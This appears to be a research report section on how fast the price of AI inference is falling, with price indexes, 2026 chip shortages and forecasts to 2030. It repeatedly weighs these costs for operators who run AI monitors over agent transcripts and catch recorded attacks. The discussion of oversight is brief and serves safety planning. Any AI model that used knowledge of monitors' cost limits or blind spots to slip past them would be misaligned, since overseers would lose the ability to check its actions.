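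Coding tasks give some of the highest rates outside Epoch AI's range. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, the cost of a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, or a factor of 64 a year. Different ways of fitting the line to the same data give factors from 33 to 146 a year. Results on Aider Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, are in the same range. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the estimated halving time is more than five months, and the interval around that estimate includes no fall at all. These tests cover different periods and very different kinds of programming, and SWE-bench Verified has too little price data to resolve the difference.

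### Why some estimates are below two

Some of the slowest estimates come from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), which sorted models by list price and measured the trend within each tier. Prices halved every 1.10 years (a factor of 1.9 per year) among economy models, which cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, and every 1.55 years (a factor of 1.6 per year) among mid-priced models. Among flagships, which cost more than $5 per million, Du found almost no trend, and time explained only 3 percent of the variation in price.

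This method is bound to understate the fall in the price of a given ability. A model that drops below $5 leaves the flagship tier, so the tier's price can never fall below $5. In one of Du's own examples, OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $2 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, a 15-fold drop that crosses from one tier to another. The tiers do describe what happens to a customer who always buys in the same price range, and who gets a better model each year with only a modest change in the price per token.

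Comparing cheap models across several years has a similar problem. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-3's price of $60 per million input tokens in 2020 with $1 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model that OpenAI launched in July 2026. The price fell by about a factor of two a year on average, but Luna can do much that GPT-3 could not.

### Price data from 2026

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), an Epoch AI report on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, gives the most recent estimate of the fixed-capability price. Since 2023, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or a factor of about 13 a year. Like Gundlach and colleagues, Roodman measures this cost rather than the price per token. The two estimates are close but not fully independent, because both use benchmark results from Epoch AI.

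In their report summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of AI inference is falling at four times the pace of DNA sequencing. In their main example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The price fell 725-fold, or roughly 80-fold a year, which is faster than the average.

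As in the earlier data, new abilities got cheaper fastest. According to *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's account of the report, the cost of achieving a score that had only just become possible fell by 66 percent a quarter, or 75-fold a year, and the decline slowed after about two years.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a very different result, using 21,024 list prices to build the kind of price index that statistical agencies use. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the list price of the same model fell by only 7 percent a year. After adjusting for the better quality of new models, the price per token fell by about 40 percent a year (95 percent interval: 10 to 59 percent), or a factor of 1.7.

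Zhu's index is lower partly because it adjusts for quality using what sellers charge for it. In this market, a model one standard deviation more capable typically cost about 75 percent more. If the average model improves by that much at the same price, the index falls 43 percent, even if another model now offers the old level of ability for a twentieth of its former price.

This does not fully explain the gap, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a given ability level and found that its price fell only 37 to 57 percent a year, depending on the level. But a version of the index that gives popular models more weight fell about 21-fold in a year for 56 models with 2025 usage data. The results depend on which models are in the sample. Zhu did not establish a decline in the price per completed task, but says the data cannot test the 13-fold estimate because they cover only 14 of the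 87 models behind it.

The 7 percent figure matters to anyone who runs a monitor. Providers rarely cut the price of an existing model by much, so most of the saving goes to operators who keep moving to newer ones. Each move means redoing some of the engineering work of setting up the monitor. If an operator finds this too expensive to do every few months, the prices it pays will fall more slowly than any of the benchmark studies suggest.

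The fall may also have paused. In the central estimate, all of the decline in Zhu's quality-adjusted index happened in 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. But the index moves mainly when important new models enter it, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna in July, so the data may end just before a large drop.

The average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from a peak of $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September, according to figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, reported by Fortune (2026). Measuring from a peak exaggerates the trend. Some of the drop also reflects a shift away from frontier models, whose share of use fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September.

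### Do benchmarks flatter small models?

Nearly all of these estimates assume that two models with the same benchmark score are equally capable. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation, and the small model may do well on familiar kinds of questions but lack the larger model's breadth. Some benchmark questions also end up in training data. In either case, the estimates would overstate how much the price of a given level of capability has fallen. Appenzeller acknowledged this possibility in 2024, and Epoch AI suspected a year later that tuning models to benchmarks had become more common.

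The upper end of Epoch AI's range is fragile. The 900-fold yearly decline depends on Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that scored 53 percent on GPQA Diamond, exactly the score it needed to qualify. With a threshold of 56 percent, Phi 4 is excluded and the fitted decline is about 250-fold a year. A single score has a standard error of about three points, so chance alone could produce a difference in scores as large as the gap between the two thresholds.

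Zhu tested the objection more broadly by looking for benchmarks on which models from different years with the same estimated ability got systematically different scores. Six of the nine benchmarks that allowed the test showed this pattern, as would be expected if questions had leaked into training data. Removing all six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it lowered the estimated annual fall in price from 40 to 29 percent under the main method, and from 59 to 32 percent under the method that gave the fastest decline. Under two of the three methods, the estimate was no longer statistically distinguishable from no decline. If the same bias affects the studies of the cheapest models, the rates they report are also too high, though Zhu's results do not show by how much.

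However, small models have also improved at practical work. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* compares GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship from eleven weeks earlier, which cost five times as much per token. Luna scored higher on only nine of the 23 benchmarks that OpenAI reported for both, but those nine included seven of the ten that involved agentic or professional tasks. It tended to score lower on academic knowledge and competition mathematics. A model that had merely memorised exam questions would probably show the reverse pattern. The scores come from OpenAI's launch material, so they may not represent Luna's performance elsewhere.

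In the same comparison, Luna scored 41.3 percent on a test of recalling details from very long texts, while GPT-5.5 scored 81.5 percent. This gap matters because a monitor may have to connect an instruction near the start of a long transcript with an action near the end. A price series based on short science questions cannot measure how much that ability costs. To measure how fast its own monitoring is getting cheaper, an operator would need to keep a fixed set of recorded attacks and harmless runs, and each year find the cheapest model that catches the same share of the attacks without more false alarms.

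## What drives the fall, and did the price rises of 2026 end it?

Inference prices are falling for several reasons, some of which may last longer than others. A token's price depends on the cost of an hour of chip time, the number of tokens the chip produces in that hour, and the seller's margin. Better hardware and algorithms reduce the cost per token, and competition reduces the margin. In 2026 chip time became more expensive, partly because of a memory shortage, but the prices of many models still dropped sharply.

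### Hardware, algorithms and competition

Gundlach and colleagues used division to estimate how much each cause contributed. Open-weight prices should stay close to the cost of chip time, so their trend should exclude changes in profit margins. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, the cost of reaching a given score with the best-value open-weight models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year.

They then removed the effect of hardware. They assumed that the same amount of computing gets 30 percent cheaper each year, so a job that costs $1 this year costs 70 cents next year. That is a 1.43-fold improvement (1 divided by 0.7), which leaves

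4.60 / 1.43 = 3.22

They attribute this remaining factor of about three a year to algorithms, meaning every technical improvement other than hardware, including better training data.

Dividing the rate for all best-value models by the rate for open-weight ones gives a rough estimate of the effect of competition. The three factors multiply to give the total:

| Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | GPQA Diamond (science) | OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) |
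|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Competition | 1.15× | 2.5× |
| Total, best-value models | 5.3× | 11.7× |

Algorithms contributed the most to falling prices on both tests, but competition mostly explains why prices fell faster in mathematics than in science. Competition is also the factor least likely to keep lowering prices at the same rate, because a seller can give up its margin only once.

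The estimate of 3.2 has a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8, even with the hardware figure treated as exact. The source for that figure gives an improvement in performance per dollar of around 30 percent a year in its title, which would make the divisor 1.3 and the result 3.5. The choice of models matters much more than the hardware figure. Across all the open-weight models in the data, including those that were poor value, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year. After the hardware adjustment, that becomes a factor of 0.85, which would mean that algorithms made a given score slightly more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers were often improving other things, such as speed. An operator gets the faster decline only by picking good-value models.

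They also cite a study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues that found a 3.1-fold improvement in the energy efficiency of AI models between 2023 and 2025, with hardware held constant. If that gain took two years, efficiency improved about 1.8-fold a year, which supports a rate slower than threefold a year.

### How algorithms save money

A mixture-of-experts model consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter used, so using only a few experts saves a lot of arithmetic. For example, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token.

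The saving in money is smaller, because the chips still have to store all the experts and move data between them. Among the open-weight models that Gundlach and colleagues compared, mixture-of-experts models were the best value at moderate and high scores. Dense models were cheaper at the lowest scores, so a small dense model might be best for a simple monitoring task. The mixture-of-experts models tended to be newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

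With distillation, the developer pays once to generate the larger model's answers, and every later request to the smaller model costs less. Replacing a dense 70-billion-parameter model with a distilled 7-billion-parameter one cuts the arithmetic per token by about 90 percent.

Caching cut the cost of the ten-step agent run by about two-thirds. It stores the intermediate numbers that a model computes for each token it reads. These numbers are specific to one model and one opening text, so a monitor that runs on a different model has to process the transcript and build its own cache. The estimates above barely cover savings from caching. Gundlach and colleagues had no historical cache prices, so they left cached tokens out of the science test and applied current cache prices to the software test.

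Shorter reasoning makes an answer cheaper because it uses fewer output tokens. At $40 per million output tokens, 4,000 tokens of reasoning cost 16 cents. If a newer model needs only 1,000 tokens to reach the same answer, the reasoning costs 4 cents at the same price per token.

### The shortage of chips and memory

Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and many AI companies rent these chips by the hour. The price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Before late 2025, most people in the market had expected H100 rents to fall as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of chip time every month. It also helps arrange rentals, so it is well informed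 but not neutral.

SemiAnalysis attributes much of the rise to agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter. Image and video generation also added to demand. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

A memory shortage made the chip shortage worse. Each chip needs enough memory to hold the model's parameters and the cached data for every conversation it is handling. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two standard types of memory were heading for about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data-centre operators responded by delaying or abandoning new installations, which held back the supply of chips for rent.

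Chip rents kept rising for most of the year. In *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 reports figures from Silicon Data, which tracks computing prices. Renting a B200, a Blackwell chip, on the spot market cost 28 percent more in November than in May. Over the same period, the price of a 12-month contract rose 22 percent and that of a 24-month contract rose 14 percent. The smaller increases on longer contracts suggest that traders expected the shortage to ease.

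Estimates from Ornn, another price-data company, are consistent with this. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* puts the hourly price of a five-year B200 contract at 54 percent of the hourly price of a one-month contract. Part of that discount reflects the customer's longer commitment and the chip's ageing. Because the prices are Ornn's estimates, chips may not have been on offer at those prices.

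By late November the market appeared to be turning. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in recent weeks. Michael Parekh's newsletter article *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026) says that SpaceX, which rents out computing from its AI data centres, cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, and that Anthropic gave some chips back. In early December, The Information reported that, according to brokers, some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed.

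These reports cover only a few weeks, and rents remain high. On November 21, Silicon Data's indexes stood at $3.10 an hour for an H100 and $6.94 for a B200. The H100 figure is not directly comparable with SemiAnalysis's $2.35, which is for one-year contracts. The B200 comparison with May, which uses a single data provider, is the clearest evidence that chip time became more expensive during the year.

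### What happened to list prices

The most capable models also became more expensive, while the price of smaller ones fell. The prices up to July in this table come from a timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), and the late-2026 prices come from the two companies' price lists and announcements.

| Model | Date of price | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
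|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | June 2026 | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | July 30, 2026 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Late 2026 | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Late 2026 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | $8.00 | $40.00 |

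OpenAI's flagship in June was GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers who moved from it to GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship in late 2026, now pay 60 percent more for input and a third more for output, while those who moved to GPT-6.2 Sol pay 60 percent less for input and two-thirds less for output. Anthropic's Fable models cost more than its Opus models, even after the price cut for Fable 5.2. The higher flagship prices continue an older pattern in which each new best model costs more than the last, so they are weak evidence that scarcity has changed the trend.

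OpenAI made the largest cut, reducing the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent about five weeks after announcing the model. Hardware could hardly have improved that much in five weeks, and the model had not changed, so OpenAI must have found a much cheaper way to run it, accepted a lower margin, or both. There is good evidence of competitive pressure. Woolf notes that on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, Luna at its old price would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Stenlund (2026) reports in *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic* that the cuts come as DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, are winning business customers in Europe and the United States.

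The price war continued into the autumn. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*).

Average prices also fell. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, which weights each model's price by usage, dropped from 79 cents per million tokens on November 14 to 65 cents a week later. As with Ramp's average, part of the drop may come from customers switching to cheaper models.

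AI companies can pay higher chip rents and still cut token prices without selling at a loss, because the cost of a token is the chip's hourly rent divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. If rent rises by 28 percent while better software doubles the chip's output, the cost per token falls by 36 percent. Phillips (2026) argues in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the industry's costs already exceed what it can charge and that the gap is widening, but higher rents alone do not establish this. Few companies publish their output per chip, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the year's price cuts came from lower costs.

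Ornn estimates that running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on a rented H100 costs as little as 27 cents per million output tokens if the chip is always busy, and 64 cents under more realistic conditions. On the A100, an older and cheaper chip, the figures are 12 and 29 cents, though these combine measurements from different set-ups. All these estimates cover only computing, but they show that an operator who runs its own monitor pays heavily for idle time. If the monitoring can wait, the operator could reduce its costs by saving up transcripts and processing them when the chips would otherwise be idle, or by using older chips.

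Ornn also finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model typically completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. At some levels of ability a closed model is cheaper, and no open model in the sample matches the best closed ones. But closed developers will find it hard to raise prices much where open models compete with them, and many monitors don't need a more capable model than those.

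### An interruption or a bend in the trend?

Scarcity can raise the price of inference once without changing how fast it falls afterwards, or it can slow the decline permanently. If algorithms reduce costs 3.2-fold a year, as estimated for GPQA Diamond, they would offset the 38 percent rise in H100 rents in a little over three months. Rents would have to rise 3.2-fold every year to stop the price of inference from falling.

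A permanent end to hardware progress would have a larger effect over time. The cost of reaching a given score with an open-weight model would fall 3.2-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold. After three years, an operator would pay about 1/33 of the starting cost, three times the roughly 1/97 implied by the old trend.

These calculations depend on the speed of algorithmic progress. At the slower rate of 1.8-fold a year, the rise in B200 rents would have cancelled nearly all of the gain, since 28 percent in six months is equivalent to 64 percent in a year. The price cuts of 2026 seem to support the faster rate, but could also reflect shrinking margins. OpenAI and Anthropic need to convince investors that their businesses are sustainable before they sell shares to the public, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026). If they have been selling some models below cost, prices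 could rise even as the cost of running those models falls.

Other technologies have gone through similar shortages. In solar, a shortage began around 2004, when subsidies, particularly in Germany, raised demand for panels faster than manufacturers could produce purified silicon. The price of silicon rose from roughly $30 a kilogram to more than $400 on the spot market in 2008. A shortage also affected lithium-ion batteries, as the price of lithium carbonate rose roughly tenfold between early 2021 and late 2022. Memory chips have regular shortages because new factories take years to build and tend to open around the same time.

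| Technology | Before | During the shortage | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules, per watt | about $3.50 to $4 (2004) | about $4 (2008) | about $1 (end of 2011) |
| Battery packs, per kilowatt-hour | $141 (2021) | $151 (2022) | $139 (2023), $115 (2024) |
| DRAM, standard 8-gigabit chip | about $3 (mid-2016) | $8.19 (September 2018) | $2.81 (end of 2019) |

The battery prices come from BloombergNEF's annual surveys, which adjust for inflation slightly differently each year. The DRAM prices come from TrendForce, a market research firm.

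Solar prices more than made up for the years when they didn't fall. If modules had started at $3.50 in 2004 and become 11 percent cheaper every year, they would have cost about $1.20 in 2013. They actually cost 82 cents, because the high price of silicon had led companies to build a lot of new capacity. Battery prices rose for only one year and were below their previous low a year later.

DRAM is the less encouraging case. After three and a half years, its price had only returned to where it started. At the 36 percent yearly fall in the older data, a $3 chip would have cost about 60 cents by then. Progress in making memory cheaper had slowed, and the boom and bust in prices made the slowdown harder to see. Likewise, a fall in GPU rents in 2027 would suggest that the shortage had ended, but it wouldn't show that the old rate of improvement had returned.

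The comparison with AI is imperfect. Silicon and lithium suppliers could expand within a few years using established methods, but AI chips depend on a handful of manufacturers, and SemiAnalysis reports shortages in advanced chip production and several kinds of memory. These shortages could therefore last longer, although the sudden surplus of servers in November suggests that a drop in demand could ease them sooner.

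The shortages also affected buyers differently. The prices of solar panels and batteries themselves stalled or rose. In 2026, the cost of running AI models on a given chip went up, but customers willing to switch models could buy the same ability for less. Developers can ease a chip shortage by changing software so that inference needs fewer chips, which is unusual. Solar panel manufacturers could make their silicon wafers thinner, but they could not cut their silicon use several-fold in a year.

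However, a pause would matter more for inference because its price has been falling quickly. A solar buyer who had counted on an 11 percent fall and got none paid about 12 percent more than planned. A monitoring operator who budgeted for a five- to tenfold fall in the price of a given ability, and saw no change for a year, would need five to ten times the planned computing budget or have to read much less of its traffic.

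## How cheap will inference be by 2030?

If the price of a given level of capability keeps falling fivefold a year, it will be 125 times lower at the start of 2030 than at the end of 2026. That is a reasonable central forecast, but the price data cover so few years that a tenfold or a thousandfold fall is also plausible. Wright's law gives the same central forecast if AI use keeps growing at its recent rate, and a much smaller fall if growth slows.

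### How many tokens AI companies process

A Wright's law forecast needs a measure of cumulative production. The nearest equivalent for AI is the number of tokens that models have processed, which a few companies disclose. Google's chief executive reported in *I/O 2026* that the company's products and services processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, about 480 trillion a year later, and more than 3,200 trillion in May 2026 (Pichai, 2026).

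Google also reports how many tokens pass through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its models. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this figure rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later. In May 2026, API traffic was equivalent to about a quarter of Google's total, so most of the tokens probably came from its own products, such as Search.

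*State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) puts the average volume of OpenAI's API at about 8.6 trillion tokens a day, or 6 billion a minute. By the end of March 2026, the API was processing more than 15 billion a minute, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models from different companies, has grown even faster. Its volume rose from 5 trillion to 25 trillion tokens a week in the six months to May 2026, according to Chowdhry (2026).

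| Tokens processed | Earlier, trillions a month | Later, trillions a month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | 480 (May 2025) | 3,200 (May 2026) | 6.7× in a year |
| Google, API only | 310 (third quarter of 2025) | 1,400 (third quarter of 2026) | 4.6× in a year |
| OpenAI, API only | 260 (reported in December 2025) | 660 (end of March 2026) | 2.5× |
| OpenRouter | about 20 (November 2025) | about 100 (May 2026) | 5× in six months |

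These series can't be added together, because a request that goes through OpenRouter to a Google model may appear in both companies' figures. They also leave out people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of how much AI people use. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that Google's totals mostly reflect computing effort, which has grown faster than actual usage. Answers are getting longer, which is a serious problem for Wright's law because it assumes that the units of production stay roughly the same.

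### Fitting Wright's law to AI

Google's three totals allow a rough estimate of cumulative production. If its monthly volume grew at a steady percentage rate between the dates Pichai gave, Google processed about 1,450 trillion tokens in the year to May 2025 and 17,200 trillion in the following year. The amount before May 2024 is unknown but was probably well under 100 trillion. On these assumptions, the cumulative total rose 12.6-fold between May 2025 and May 2026, from about 1,480 trillion to 18,700 trillion. Adding two more of Google's monthly figures from The Decoder (980 trillion in June 2025 and 1,300 trillion that autumn) raises the increase to about 14.5-fold but hardly changes the results below.

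Sahal's identity, μ = ωr, then gives the learning rate. The price falls fivefold a year, so μ, the yearly change in its log, is −1.61. Cumulative tokens rise 12.6-fold a year, so r, the yearly change in their log, is 2.53. The exponent ω is then −0.64, and each doubling of cumulative tokens cuts the price by 36 percent, almost the same as the learning rate of 38 percent for DRAM.

Other reasonable choices of data give very different learning rates, so the agreement with DRAM is less impressive than it looks. The next table repeats the calculation for two other token series and for Roodman's estimate of a 13-fold yearly fall. For the Google API and OpenRouter, the calculation assumes that cumulative tokens grow as fast as current volume, which is true only if growth has been steady.

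| Token series | Yearly growth in cumulative tokens | Learning rate if price falls 5× a year | Learning rate if price falls 13× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, API only | 4.6× | 52% | 69% |
| Google, all products | 12.6× | 36% | 50% |
| OpenRouter | 25× | 29% | 42% |

The data are therefore consistent with a learning rate anywhere from 29 to 69 percent. This range comes entirely from the choice of which tokens and prices to include in the calculation, and does not account for measurement error.

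### Why the fit proves little

If price and production both follow steady exponential trends, they will fit Wright's law whether or not production affects the price. AI prices and token volumes have both changed roughly exponentially for a few years, so a good fit was almost certain.

A better test requires production growth to vary. Lafond and colleagues show mathematically that the more past growth fluctuated, the more precisely a forecaster can estimate the exponent, because the data then include the effects of both fast and slow growth. Google's growth slowed. Its cumulative tokens doubled about four to six times in the year to May 2025, depending on how many it had processed before, and 3.7 times in the following year. Under Wright's law, if prices fell fivefold in the second year, they should have fallen roughly seven- to twelvefold in the first. But the 90 percent interval for the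 yearly fall in the price of a given score on the GPQA Diamond science test is 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold, so price estimates are too imprecise to detect a slowdown of that size.

There is also little reason to think that processing tokens is what makes them cheaper. Better algorithms contributed more than hardware to the fall in GPQA Diamond prices. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) similarly assume in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4 in a ninefold yearly fall, which leaves a factor of 6.4 for algorithms. Most algorithmic savings come from research and training. For example, a laboratory can distil a large model into a small one before the small one serves any customers.

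Operating at scale does help in some ways. Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had used engineering and hardware improvements to cut the cost of responses in AI Mode, its conversational search service, to the lowest level since launch. A company that answers a billion people's questions has a strong incentive to find such savings and plenty of data on where the computing time goes.

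Greater use of AI may also lower prices indirectly by paying for research. OpenAI describes a "flywheel" in which more use brings in more revenue, which it spends on better models and cheaper delivery. Lafond and colleagues cite a similar argument by Sinclair and others about other industries, that production experience leads a company to expect more future production, which gives it more reason to invest in research. If AI works the same way, prices depend on expected use and research spending, and cumulative tokens are only a rough proxy for them.

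Price also affects use. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* estimates that OpenRouter's volume reached about 250 trillion tokens a month in mid-2026, while its revenue per token fell by about 60 percent. Sacra attributes both changes to developers moving easy and moderately difficult work to cheaper open models.

The choice of model matters because token growth will probably slow. If Google's monthly volume kept growing 6.7-fold a year until May 2029, it would reach about four million tokens a day for every person on Earth, or about 20 runs of the ten-step agent task priced earlier. Heavy use of agents could make that possible, but it would be a very large change in three years. With the 36 percent learning rate, Wright's law implies the following:

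| Yearly growth in cumulative tokens | Yearly fall in price | Fall after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 12.6× (the recent rate) | 5× | 125× |
| 4.6× (the recent rate for Google's API) | 2.6× | 18× |
| 3× | 2× | 8× |

Under the time trend, prices fall 125-fold in all three cases. The time trend is a better basis for the main forecast because the evidence that use drives prices down is weak for AI. The Wright's law figures are still a useful warning that prices may fall less if use grows slowly, because slower growth would probably also mean less money for research.

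### A forecast with its error

The central forecast takes the fivefold yearly fall from the GPQA Diamond estimate and extends it for three years, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives a range around it. With three annual changes as the record and a three-year horizon, the expected squared error in the log of the price is

K²(3 + 3²/3) = 6K²

K is the size of a typical yearly shock. Future shocks and uncertainty about the past trend contribute equally to the forecast's uncertainty, because the horizon is as long as the record. If K is 0.38, about the value for DRAM, the standard deviation is 0.93. A 90 percent range extends 1.645 standard deviations, or a factor of 4.6, either way, so it would run from a 27-fold to a 580-fold fall.

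DRAM's volatility (K = 0.38) is probably too low for forecasting the cost of inference. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, squared errors were about twice what the simple formula predicts, and doubling the variance raises K to 0.54. A K of 0.6 allows for this and a little more.

Even 0.6 may be too low, because K tends to be larger for technologies that improve faster, rising by about 0.76 for each unit of the yearly log rate. DRAM improved at a log rate of 0.45 a year, while a fivefold yearly fall is a log rate of 1.61. Extrapolating from DRAM to the faster rate gives a K of about 1.26, but this goes far beyond Farmer and Lafond's data, in which even DNA sequencing had a rate of only 0.84.

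The table applies each value to a job that costs $1,000 at the end of 2026. The central forecast for early 2030 is $8 in every case.

| Assumed K | 90% range for the fall in price | 90% range for the cost of the job | Chance that the fall is less than tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 27× to 580× | $1.70 to $37 | 0.3% |
| 0.6 | 11× to 1,400× | $0.70 to $90 | 4% |
| 1.26 | 0.8× to 20,000× | $0.05 to $1,300 | 21% |

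All three volatilities are assumptions, because three annual changes are too few to measure K for inference, but the price estimates provide a check. The interval for GPQA Diamond suggests that the true yearly fall could be anywhere from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold. Over three years, that compounds to a fall of between 14-fold and 1,500-fold, even without future shocks. With K at 0.38, the lowest of the three values, the formula attributes a much narrower range to uncertainty about the trend, about 42-fold to 370-fold. That range is too narrow, so an operator planning a budget would be safer using the second row or something wider.

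The choice of trend matters as much as the choice of K. A tenfold yearly fall would make a given capability 1,000 times cheaper after three years, and Roodman's 13-fold fall would make it about 2,200 times cheaper. Zhu's quality-adjusted price index follows the average price of models on sale, and its 40 percent yearly decline would make tokens less than five times cheaper over the same period.

### A forecast for a model of fixed size

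The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) predicts a much slower decline. It expects that by 2030 the cost of running a trillion-parameter language model will be more than 90 percent lower than in 2025. A 90 percent fall over five years works out to a factor of about 1.6 a year, compared with a factor of five in the central forecast above.

The two forecasts are compatible because they measure different things. Gartner holds the size of the model constant and expects savings from better chips, higher chip utilisation, improved model designs, and the use of phones and other local devices for some work. A customer who needs a certain level of performance can also save by moving to a smaller model that has become good enough, or to one that reaches the answer in fewer tokens. Moving to a distilled model a tenth of the size immediately cuts the arithmetic by about 90%, roughly the fall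 in cost that Gartner expects over five years at a fixed size. If the price of a fixed capability fell fivefold each year and Gartner's rate were also right, smaller models, shorter answers and thinner margins would together have to contribute a further factor of about three each year.

Gartner is also forecasting the provider's cost, and it expects providers to keep some of the savings. It modelled one set of scenarios using the newest chips and another using a representative mix of available chips. Costs in the mixed scenarios are considerably higher, so a provider with old hardware may not see the headline saving.

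Gartner nevertheless expects total spending on inference to rise. It estimates that an agent uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot. If tokens become ten times cheaper, a task done by an agent would cost half as much as it does with a chatbot today at the low end of that range, and three times as much at the high end. Spending already showed signs of rising in May 2026, when Pichai remarked that many companies had used up their annual token budgets.

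The fixed-size forecast is more relevant to an operator that keeps the same monitor to avoid repeating the engineering work. At Gartner's rate, a $1,000 job would still cost that operator about $250 after three years, compared with $8 for one that always moved to the cheapest adequate model.

### Will the burden of inference last?

Toby Ord and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI disagree about how long the cost of inference will hold back AI. Their exchange, in early 2026, is largely about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. In Denain's summary, the first of Ord's two claims is that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, so a developer gets the benefit only by paying for more inference. This cost recurs every time someone uses the model, whereas a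 developer can spread the cost of training over all its users.

Ord also claims that reinforcement learning uses computing inefficiently. He bases this on two graphs OpenAI published of the mathematics contest scores of o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much computing for inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half the gain. Matching the larger gain through reinforcement learning would take two such increases, or 10,000 times as much computing. If Ord is right, developers will rely heavily on inference for further progress, and each new ability will be expensive to use.

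Denain agrees that longer outputs account for much of the benefit but thinks the cost of any given ability will fall quickly, by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year. For example, in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used roughly 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million to match that score. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold, but over eight months that is equivalent to a fivefold fall in a year. One comparison on one benchmark is weak evidence for a general rate, but it does show that the long outputs Ord is concerned about can become much shorter without a loss of performance.

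At the upper end of Denain's range, a software task that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. Denain also cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that even the initial cost should be compared with what a person would charge for the same work.

Denain is more cautious about Ord's second claim. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its graphs, and the slopes depend on a handful of points. OpenAI probably had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient then, because it was still a small part of the total training cost. In a later study that Denain cites, a better training method raised scores more than twice as much as an older one for the same increase in computing, although at a much smaller scale.

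We can express the disagreement as a delay. Suppose Ord is right that new abilities will depend more on inference, and suppose the next important one initially costs 25 times what it otherwise would. If its price then falls fivefold a year, it will reach any given price two years later. At tenfold a year, the delay is about 17 months. Most users can tolerate that, since they can wait or use people in the meantime. The delay is harder to accept for monitoring, which needs the new ability as soon as attackers have it.

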